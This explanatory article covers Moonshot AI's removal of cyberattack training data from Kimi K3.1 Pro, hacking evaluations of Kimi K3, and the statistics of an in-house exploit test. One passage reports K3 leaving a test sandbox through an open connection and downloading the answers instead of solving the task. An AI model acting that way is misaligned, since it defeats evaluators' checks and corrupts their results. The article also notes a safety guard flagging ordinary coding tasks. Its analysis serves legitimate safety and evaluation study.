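# How Moonshot AI limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro

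## Kimi K3.1 Pro and how a language model learns to hack

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to write, reason and operate other software. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced it on 23 October 2026 (24 October in Beijing) and published its weights on 4 November. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training before publishing the weights, because such models can also help people break into computer systems.

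Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Its main models are all named Kimi. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had 1 trillion parameters, or weights. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion, more than any other open model at the time, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Its weights went online on 27 July.

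K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Only some are active because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. K3 contains 896 smaller networks, the experts, and a routing component that sends each token (a word or a piece of one) through only 16 of them. This gives the model the capacity of a very large network at a running cost closer to that of a small one.

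### Open-weight and hosted models

Most people use language models hosted on the developer's servers. The developer of a hosted model can refuse requests, monitor accounts, and cut off accounts. It can also add a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them. K3.1 Pro was a hosted model for its first twelve days, available only through Moonshot's apps and API.

On 4 November it became an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. A copy on someone else's machine sends nothing back to Moonshot, and its answers don't pass through Moonshot's servers. The owner of the copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose. Moonshot's license for K3 expressly let developers do this, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported, and it is much of the appeal of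 open weights. The coding company Cursor, for instance, used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. But nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so any restraint Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to keep had to be in the weights on the day of release.

K3.1 Pro is much harder to run than to download, though. Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Home computers can't handle that. For K3, Moonshot recommended linked systems of 64 or more specialized chips. In practice, running these models privately requires owning or renting a small data center's worth of equipment. Those who can do so include companies, universities, governments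 and presumably some well-organized criminals.

### How training produces a skill

Developers train a language model in stages, and it can pick up a skill such as hacking at any of them. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous amount of general text and code. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Nobody has to add hacking on purpose at this stage, because the public web contains many bug reports, security advisories and the source code of faulty programs. A network that learns to predict such text well also learns a good deal about how software breaks.

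Mid-training comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully selected body of data. A developer who wants a strong coding model might use real software projects and records of agents working on them. The effects of this choice show up early. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot despite the name, describes tests of each model after every stage of mid-training. The developers had mixed examples of instructions and answers into the mid-training data, and the models then reached scores on a standard instruction-following test that developers normally see only at the end of training.

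The rest of training is called post-training. The model usually learns from worked examples first and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. K3's post-training was more elaborate. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, an outsider's notes on Moonshot's technical report, Moonshot started with worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions, divided by subject and by how long the model reasons, and finally trained a single model to match the specialists.

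Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Models have improved so quickly at coding partly because a computer can test the programs they write. A computer can also check whether an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of a security flaw, succeeds against its target. Exploit tasks are therefore about as convenient for training as ordinary programming tasks, and a developer who wanted a model to be good at them would know how to train it.

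Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the new model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Moonshot started with K3 and put much more computing power into post-training, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once, with coding prominent among them. Leaving hacking material out of this additional training can keep the model from learning new hacking skills, but K3's weights already contained what it had learned about software security before the training began.

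### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and attacking a network

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. Finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for it and attacking a whole network are different skills.

Suppose a library has a program that prints name labels for its members. The program sets aside space in memory for twenty letters and stores the number of copies to print directly after it. The programmer did not think of longer names. When a librarian types a name of twenty-three letters, the last three overwrite the copy count, and the printer prints several hundred labels.

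Plenty of people could find the flaw by noticing that long names and runaway printing go together, and tracing this to a missing check on length. To write an exploit, someone has to work out which letters at the end of a name the computer will read as exactly seven copies, and the trick has to work on every try. That requires knowing exactly how the program lays out its memory. Many flaws never lead to a working exploit, because the program just crashes.

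The most serious result of an exploit is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. This could happen in the library if memory were laid out so that the extra letters overwrote the record of which instruction the computer carries out next, instead of a copy count. A suitably chosen name could then give the attacker control of the whole machine.

Even so, the attacker would control only the computer that prints labels, and the membership records are on another one. To reach them, the attacker has to learn what other machines exist, find one that accepts connections from the label computer, perhaps find a password left in a file, and keep track of all this over dozens of steps, some of which will fail. Several of the steps may not need an exploit. Someone can be good at this kind of work and bad at working out memory layouts, or the reverse.

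Ordinary debugging skill helps throughout an attack, which differs from repair mostly in what one does with the findings. A programmer who gets the complaint about the labels will reproduce the fault, guess at a cause, change one thing and look at what happens. An attacker finds the flaw in the same way, then repeats the routine until a half-working exploit works fully. On a network, an attacker who reads an error message correctly knows whether the password was wrong or the machine was switched off.

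There is some evidence of this overlap in language models, too. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of that model, reports in a footnote to its benchmark results that 10% of the tasks on the company's in-house coding test set off the "cyber guard" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model in the comparison. The footnote doesn't break down those tasks, so some may have been genuine security work, and the guard may have been oversensitive. Either way, OpenAI's safeguard could not cleanly separate a programming test from hacking, and a developer who sorts training data faces much the same difficulty.

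### What Kimi K3 could do

K3 is the baseline for measuring K3.1 Pro. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 within a week of its release. They published their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it in August. They used one test of exploit writing and one of attacking a network.

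To test exploit writing, they chose ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks involve vulnerabilities from after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each task supplies the flaw, so the model does not have to find it. The score depends on how far the model gets through a series of stages: reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, reading and writing memory at will, controlling what the program does next, and finally executing arbitrary code.

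K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai and until then the open-weight model most capable of hacking, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which K3 achieved on none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models achieved on about 20. K3 earned all its points at the lower levels, by triggering faults in a browser engine and often making some use of them.

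The network test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network for safely measuring attack skills. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and the two institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5.

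K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. Until then only four publicly released models had done so, all of them hosted, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten shows that K3 can complete the attack, but it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it to and supplies the initial access. They also noted that nobody defends the range's network, that setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and that the designers built in a path to the end, which a real company's network may not have.

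The two results support the distinction in the library example, because the model carried out a complete attack on a network even though it could not finish a single browser exploit.

The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions run with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either the exploits or the network attack. The figures therefore show a US lead in ability, but not which model would have been more useful to an attacker in July 2026, a question on which it matters a good deal that K3 attempted the attacks. The assessment was also preliminary, because the way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

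Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own machines and reached a broadly similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It used three sets of tasks. K3 did well on the short, self-contained tasks, including some that involved breaking encryption and exploiting browsers. The middle set, CyScenarioBench, consists of multi-stage attacks, and K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve one of them. GLM-5.2 had solved none, and at the end of 2025 every model with published results, including hosted ones, had scored zero. On FrontierCyber, which asks for original vulnerability research on real targets, K3 made progress but completed no tasks. Irregular gives no success rates, so we can't tell how close K3 came on the tasks it failed.

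Irregular's account of what K3 was good at is more useful than the tally. K3 turned partial access into complete attacks by adapting public techniques, working out why an attempt had failed, and checking each stage before moving to the next. Much of that is debugging. Irregular also thinks K3 trailed the best hosted models more in reliability over long, difficult tasks than in knowledge of security. If that is right, reinforcement learning on long, ordinary programming tasks, which Moonshot used heavily for K3.1 Pro, should make a model better at hacking even if none of the tasks involves an attack.

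In August the security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a test environment through an internet connection left open by mistake, and had downloaded the answers instead of solving the task (The Next Web, *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026). K3 attacked nobody. The environment was built with the UK institute's free software, and a representative of the institute told Bloomberg that the problem was how the firm had configured the software (carried by Insurance Journal, 2026).

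K3 came close to the best US models at programming in general but was much weaker at exploits. On Moonshot's own exploit test, too, it solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The Decoder has offered a conjecture about why, based on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser. He alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of Fable, one of the Claude models from the US company Anthropic, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would include plenty of programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers might therefore also be much weaker at exploits than at programming.

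If the idea is right, K3 was an accidental case of data filtering, the removal of chosen material from training so that a model learns less of a subject. But the evidence is circumstantial, because it depends on an accusation and on test results that also fit other explanations. The Decoder (2026) reported when the weights came out that K3 also lagged in mathematics, which safety classifiers do not block. Open-weight models were in any case behind on cyber tasks, by four to seven months on an earlier estimate from the UK institute, and K3's results were in line with that.

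## What Moonshot removed from training and the release rule it stated

Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, though K3's weakness at exploits may have been accidental. It explained the step in the cybersecurity section of its launch announcement. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article on the release, calls that section frank and unusual for a model launch, but warns that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Moonshot named the kinds of data it had removed and gave its reasons for publishing the weights anyway, but it gave few details that an outsider could check.

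### Where the ability came from

As Moonshot scaled up post-training, its team noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The team had not deliberately added data on cyberattack and defense, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *全球最大开源模型再突破！京企月之暗面发布新一代大模型* (2026). They traced the improvement to security-related content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix.

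Maier's conclusion that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose goes too far for the reinforcement learning tasks. A web page about a software flaw can end up in a huge text collection without anyone noticing, but a reinforcement learning task is harder to overlook because someone has to supply a target for the model to work on and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. The security tasks may have come in with a large collection of programming problems, and some may have been repair jobs or harmless puzzles. Moonshot may well not have set out to build a hacking model, but its training did reward the model for completing security tasks.

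The mid-training content is a less obvious cause. It was fixed before post-training began, so it can't by itself explain why the ability rose as post-training grew. The two probably worked together, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already gets right some of the time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model gets 16 attempts at each exploit task and only a complete exploit counts. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success on a given task, so it learns nothing from nearly all the tasks. If mid-training has raised its success rate to one in twenty, the chance is 56%, and it can learn from more than half of the tasks. A modest amount of mid-training content could therefore make reinforcement learning much more productive.

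Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports Moonshot's view that a model also improves at cyber tasks by getting better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions, even after the developer stops training it on hacking.

### What the two removals can reach

Moonshot removed the security content from the mid-training data and the security tasks from reinforcement learning. It kept the general coding tasks, such as writing and debugging programs.

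Filtering the mid-training data was probably the harder job, because the security content was scattered through general material. A tutorial on writing exploits is easy to recognize, but much of the other security content is not. In the earlier example of the library's label program, the programmer who repairs it adds a line that checks the length of the name, with a note that long names used to overwrite the number of copies. This is a good example of a careful repair for a model learning to program, but it also shows where to look for such a flaw and what the flaw does. Removing every repair of this kind would also remove a lot of ordinary programming, while keeping them all would leave much of the security content in the data.

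Reinforcement learning tasks are easier to sort because each one has a goal and a check for success. A developer can drop every task in which success means producing a working exploit. The model then gets no direct practice at writing exploits, though it still practices the skills that writing exploits shares with other programming.

In an example from the launch announcement, Moonshot AI had K3.1 Pro simulate a walking human using an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. Over 167 missions, K3.1 Pro diagnosed faults and adjusted the walking program until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. It also corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. When repeated adjustments failed to improve the arm movements, it ran separate experiments to find out how the simulator behaved. Maier rightly calls this an anecdote and not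 a measurement, but no security filter would remove such a task, and someone with a half-working exploit needs the same persistence and willingness to stop and investigate.

There is also some evidence from ordinary users that these general skills improved. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real working sessions, and it used more than 17,500 of them for K3.1 Pro. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above the average model for running commands reliably, while K3 had scored 4.5% below it. An agent attacking a network also has to run commands reliably, so it is not surprising that the released model still solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals.

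### What K3.1 Pro inherits from K3

Moonshot described removing material from mid-training and reinforcement learning, but not from pretraining. It describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained K3, so what K3 learned about software security from the public web is presumably still in the weights. Some of that knowledge may have faded as the weights adapted to new tasks, though constant training on programming would tend to preserve knowledge of memory and program flow.

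How much else K3.1 Pro inherits depends on which version of K3 Moonshot started from, which the phrase "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" doesn't specify. If Moonshot started from the finished K3, K3.1 Pro also inherits whatever K3 learned from security material during its mid-training and reinforcement learning. If Moonshot went back to an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and repeated the later stages with cleaned data, K3.1 Pro inherits only what K3 had learned before that checkpoint.

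问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones, with layers that compare it with only a selection. This reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A network with replaced parts normally needs more training on general text before it works well again. The change is therefore a small clue that Moonshot may have run an extra round of mid-training on top of K3 and filtered the data for that round. If so, the filtering would have kept out new security material but would not have removed what K3 had already learned from older material.

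Moonshot plans to apply such controls at every stage of training from now on, according to 北京日报. Read literally, that would include pretraining, so a new Kimi model trained from scratch could start without much of the material that K3.1 Pro inherits. But the wording is loose and may refer only to the later stages.

### The release rule

Moonshot stated two principles for publishing weights. The first is not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The second is to gradually raise the cyber ability available in open weights, according to 北京日报.

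The "absolute frontier" is the best that any model can do, whether hosted or open. The first principle therefore requires only that some other model already be at least as good at hacking, and it sets no level of skill that is too dangerous to publish. Constantin paraphrases the aim as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. That would be a much stricter rule, because open-weight models are behind the best hosted ones. A developer who followed it could never publish the open model most capable of hacking. Moonshot's quoted words support the looser reading.

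Moonshot also claimed that some hosted models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still ahead of it. K3.1 Pro was announced on 23 October, so those models were out by late July, around the time of K3's release. Maier relays the claim as a statement about K3.1 Pro, and 北京日报 does not list it with the two principles, so the three-month gap may be longer or shorter for future releases.

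The two principles are compatible because the best hosted models keep improving. Suppose they solve 50 out of 100 exploit tasks in January, 70 in April and 85 in July. A developer who stays three months behind them could publish the weights of a model that solves almost 50 tasks in April and one that solves almost 70 in July. The permitted level rises each time, without anyone having to decide that the higher level is safe. If the hosted models stopped improving, the permitted level would stop rising.

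Moonshot also has to determine which model is behind. It compared them on its own exploit test, and Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison. Even an accurate result would cover only one part of "cyber capability". K3 completed no browser exploits in the government test but carried out an entire network attack, so a model's rank in one skill is a poor guide to its rank in the other. The principle is also an aim that Moonshot set for itself, and Moonshot decides which models to compare and whether the result is good enough.

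AsiaOne reports that about a week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft rules were still open for public comment when K3.1 Pro came out. A company whose weights can be downloaded anywhere in the world has reason to follow such rules closely. However, Moonshot is very unlikely to have made the removals in response to the published draft, since training a model of this size takes longer than a week, though it may have expected similar rules.

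### Moonshot's case for defenders

Moonshot published the weights because it believes open weights do more than closed ones would for people who need these skills for defense. If a capable model is openly available and runs on machines its users control, more teams can inspect the code they maintain. Moonshot mentioned older systems in particular, which rarely get a security review. The library's label program would be a typical case, since nobody is likely to pay an expert to look for flaws in it. Moonshot also argues that all software becomes safer in the long run if the ability spreads gradually instead of staying with a few closed systems.

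This has some merit. The safeguards on hosted models can interfere with legitimate work, as they did when OpenAI's cyber guard reacted to 10% of the tasks on Moonshot's coding test. A bank or hospital may also have rules against sending its code to another company's servers, but it can check the code privately with its own copy of the model.

But K3.1 Pro is too large for many of the people who look after neglected software to run themselves. A few volunteers maintaining an old program don't have the small data center it needs, so they would have to use a copy on someone else's servers and give up some of the control that Moonshot's argument relies on. Larger organizations are better able to run their own copy, and they have a choice of hardware. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for the model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

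The argument is also hard to reconcile with the removals, because if skill with vulnerabilities is so useful to defenders, reducing it hurts them too. Moonshot could answer that defenders and attackers need different skills. A defender has to find and repair a flaw, and needs a working exploit mainly to prove that the flaw is serious, while an attacker usually can't get far without one. A removal that made the model worse at writing exploits but no worse at finding and repairing flaws would therefore favor defenders. Moonshot's reported comparison measures exploit development when the model is given the source code and a hint, so it doesn't show whether the model also got worse at finding flaws unaided or at repairing them.

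### Gaps in the disclosure

It is unclear what Moonshot counted as cyber-related. Maier notes that the announcement contains no information on training data or computing power, and press accounts describe the removed material differently. AsiaOne calls it "cyber-related data", while 北京日报 describes it as data on cyberattack and defense. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *中国最强开源模型杀到！Kimi K3.1 Pro剥离网络攻击数据* (2026) that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks. Antipov writes that Moonshot removed part of the material on finding vulnerabilities and on offensive operations.

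These are paraphrases in three languages, so their exact wording may not be reliable, but the difference is important. If Moonshot filtered out material on both attack and defense, it may have removed advice on securing a server along with the exploits, which would hurt the people it wants to help. If it filtered out only material on attacks, the model could still learn a good deal about how flaws arise.

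It is also unclear how much Moonshot removed, since "part of the material" could mean a small share or almost all of it. If Moonshot removed nearly all the security material from these two stages and the score fell by only about a tenth, more filtering of the same kind would achieve little, but if it removed a small share, a more thorough filter might lower the score much further.

快科技 concludes that the removals hardly hurt the model's general ability, because it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. These scores show that K3.1 Pro is good at programming, but not how much the removals lowered its score. If a version without the removals had scored 70%, they would have lowered the score by more than four points, and K3.1 Pro would still be ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

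K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 also doesn't show whether the filtering weakened its ordinary programming ability. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, but K3.1 Pro had much more post-training, which could hide a loss. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions on an ordinary programming test would be more useful. Moonshot evidently has both versions, since it ran its exploit test on them.

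Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Antipov notes that at launch nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the ability this way, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that the limit would last. A developer can test this before release by fine-tuning a copy and recording how much data and computing power it takes to restore the ability. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate license for the weights under the model's name. A license can forbid certain uses, but it doesn't change what the model can do.

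The hosted model is probably the same as the downloadable one, with the same data removed, but this is not certain. Moonshot gave the 81.0% score as K3.1 Pro's when the model was available only through its apps and API, and it promised to publish "the full model weights" of that model. However, Maier and Constantin both connect the removals with the open release, and Moonshot has less need of them on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts. If the two models differ, outside tests that went through Moonshot's servers did not measure the model people can download.

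## How much the removal changed on Moonshot's own test

Moonshot measured the effect of the removals on xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished in-house exploit test. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removals solved 90.5%. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot concluded that filtering the data reduced the model's ability to attack. That is plausible, but the test is probably too small to show it.

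### What the test measures

Each task reproduces a real vulnerability. Antipov lists flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers), JavaScriptCore (which runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser), the mail server Exim and the graphics component VirGL. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment, and prove that it worked by retrieving a hidden string. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

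According to Maier, the flaws were recently disclosed and the software's protections were switched on. These protections make a flaw harder to exploit even when nobody has repaired it. A common one changes where a program keeps things in memory each time it starts. In the library's label program, the copy count always came directly after the name, so a long name overwrote it. If the program kept the count somewhere different each time it started, a name that worked one day might do nothing the next. It isn't clear which protections Moonshot used, and some are much stronger than others.

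Antipov warns that a score of 81% does not mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs of someone's choosing. The model had a hint and the code, and there was no hard limit on time or on how much text it could produce. The warning is fair, but the test does resemble one real situation. When an open-source project announces a flaw, many users take weeks to install the repair. During those weeks, an attacker can read the announcement and the code, which is roughly what Moonshot gave the model.

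xdev-bench-hard may be easier than some public tests. K3 solved a third of the tasks in xdev-bench-hard, but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 browser tasks in ExploitBench, the test that the British and American institutes used. Browser engines may be harder targets than most of the software in Moonshot's test, or Moonshot may have given K3 more time or other resources.

### The scores

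Constantin gives four scores from Moonshot, including one for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a third party and is less certain. The last two columns of the table are estimates, explained below.

| Model | Score | Failure rate | Tasks solved, if there are 21 | Success per attempt, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
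| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 21 | no estimate |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. Describing this as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, makes the same change sound larger. The version without the removals scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released model kept about five sixths of that gain.

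Three attempts per task can hide part of a loss, because a model that fails more often may still succeed on its second or third try. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt will score 1 − (1 − *p*)³. Solving for *p* gives about 54% without the removal, 42% with it and 13% for K3. By this estimate, the removal reduced the chance of success on a single attempt by about a fifth. Under the same assumptions, more attempts would make up for most of the loss, since with six attempts the released model would solve 96% of the tasks and the version without the removal 99%.

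Both assumptions are rough. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that misreads a program once may misread it the same way on all three attempts. In the most extreme case, the released model would solve some tasks on every attempt and the rest on none, so its success rate on a single attempt would also be 81%. If each attempt starts afresh, the average single-attempt success rate is between 42% and 81% for the released model and between 54% and 90% for the other version. Moonshot could settle this by publishing the first-attempt results.

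### How many tasks there are

Neither Antipov nor Maier gives the number of tasks, but the scores limit what it could be. A model can't score 33.3% on a test with ten tasks, for example. All five scores fit a test of 21 tasks, on which the models would have solved 7, 17, 18, 19 and 21.

If the test had fewer than 200 tasks, the four scores that come from Moonshot fit only 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. (The score of 100% is less certain, but it fits any number of tasks.) The most likely number is 21, because with 42 tasks all four models would have had to solve an even number of them, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. With 63 tasks, the coincidence would be even less likely.

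This is an inference and could be wrong. For example, seven tasks with three separately counted attempts each would produce the same percentages, though that doesn't match the descriptions of the test and would make the sample even smaller. Averages over many repeated runs would usually not fall so close to multiples of one twenty-first, so Moonshot probably reported a single set of three attempts for each model.

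If there are 21 tasks, the version without the removals failed two and the released model failed four, so the measured effect of the removal is two tasks. If the removal made no difference and the six failures fell at random among the 42 results, a split at least this uneven would occur about two-thirds of the time. This probability, about 0.66, is the *p*-value from Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

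Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as separate samples, although both versions attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be better, but Moonshot hasn't released the results needed for it. That comparison probably wouldn't make the difference statistically significant either. Even in the most favorable case, where the released model failed the same two tasks as the other version and two more, the *p*-value would be 0.5.

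The removal may still have worked much better than the published scores suggest. The test had so few tasks that a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 13. There is also good reason to expect some loss, since a model that gets no practice at writing exploits should be worse at it.

K3.1 Pro solved ten more tasks than K3, and the same statistical test gives a *p*-value of about 0.004. Twenty-one tasks are therefore enough to show that K3.1 Pro is better at exploits than K3, but not that the filtered version is worse than the unfiltered one.

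### What a larger test could show

If the test had been ten times as large and the two versions had solved 170 and 190 of 210 tasks, the percentages would be the same, but the *p*-value would be below 0.01. With around 130 tasks, a measured difference of exactly this size would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. But a true difference of 9.5 points will sometimes look smaller by chance, so a developer planning such a test would want closer to 210 tasks, which would give about an 80% chance of detecting it.

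Small tests are common in this field. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, which has 45 tasks based on 40 disclosed flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. A test of this size can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it would also have been too small to reliably detect the effect of the removal.

A much larger test was available, though. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks covering ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. On that many tasks, a difference of 9.5 points would have a margin of error of about three points either way. Testers can also turn individual protections on and off, which would show whether the removal hurt the model more on well-protected targets. The tasks differ from Moonshot's in that the model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. Anthropic had already used both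 ExploitBench and ExploitGym to test its own Claude Mythos Preview, working with the researchers behind them.

Running all 898 tasks on two versions of a very large model would be expensive, but training both versions must already have cost Moonshot far more than running a few hundred extra tasks would.

Testing on more tasks would measure the difference between the two models more precisely, but it wouldn't show for certain that the removal caused the difference. Moonshot compared only one model of each kind, and two training runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models, because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts happen to succeed early on. To be sure of the cause, Moonshot would have to train several models of each kind. That is hardly practical with 2.8 trillion parameters, though a developer could do it with a much smaller model.

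### The change in rank

The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score on this test from above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's to below it, so Moonshot could point to another open model that scored higher. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have had the highest known score of any published open-weight model.

If there are 21 tasks, DeepSeek's model is one task behind the unfiltered version and one task ahead of the released one. One changed result would have produced a tie in either comparison, and two would have reversed the order. DeepSeek's model also beat K3.1 Pro on a separate test of attacks on web software, solving 21 of 100 tasks to K3.1 Pro's 12 (BB Arena, *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, 2026).

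Moonshot's first release principle was not to publish weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. The unfiltered version scored 90.5%, below the 100% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model that was already available for comparison when K3 came out in July. On this test, then, Moonshot could have kept to its principle without removing anything. The removal mattered only under the stricter rule that Constantin's paraphrase suggests, that a new open model should not go beyond what other open models can do.

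Moonshot may have wanted a safety margin, or it may have compared the models in ways it didn't publish. A margin would be sensible, because the test is weak evidence even for the claim that K3.1 Pro is behind the best hosted models. The difference between K3.1 Pro's 17 solved tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 has a *p*-value of about 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved every task, so the test can't measure how far ahead it is.

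### Whether general skill explains the rest

Moonshot says the score remained high because general programming and debugging skill carries over to exploits. The scores partly support this. K3.1 Pro solved 47.7 percentage points more of the tasks than K3, even though Moonshot had filtered the security material out of its later training. If that material had been the main source of the improvement, removing it should have reduced the gain by far more than a sixth.

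The argument would be stronger if Moonshot had said how much it removed. Any exploit tasks or tutorials that the filter missed could account for some of the improvement. K3.1 Pro also inherited K3's security knowledge, and more reinforcement learning may have made it better at using that knowledge. In that case, general training would have improved the model's hacking only because it already had the security knowledge.

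Ordinary programming tests give mixed evidence on whether better programming explains the gain on the exploit test. K3.1 Pro failed 71% less often than K3 on the exploit test, but only about an eighth less often on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks. Such a small improvement in programming seems unlikely to produce such a large one in exploits. But another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4, shows a comparably large improvement. K3 scored 21.5%, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), an announcement by Cognition, which makes coding agents. Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro. The two companies may have run the test differently, but their scores for GPT-6 Astra are almost the same, 57.9% and 58.2%, so the comparison is probably fair.

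In Terminal-Bench 4, agents carry out difficult tasks by typing commands, running programs and responding to the results. Writing an exploit is similar work. If skill carries over between the two, persistence probably matters more than the ability to write good code.

The results for K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to reconcile with Moonshot's explanation. In Cognition's results, the two models are close on three of four coding tests. K3 scored 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5%. On DeepSWE 1.1 they scored 68.5% and 72.7%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 they were half a point apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead only on Terminal-Bench 4, where it scored 37.3%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of Moonshot's exploit tasks, while K3 solved a third. K3.1 Pro far surpassed GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4 but still solved fewer exploit tasks.

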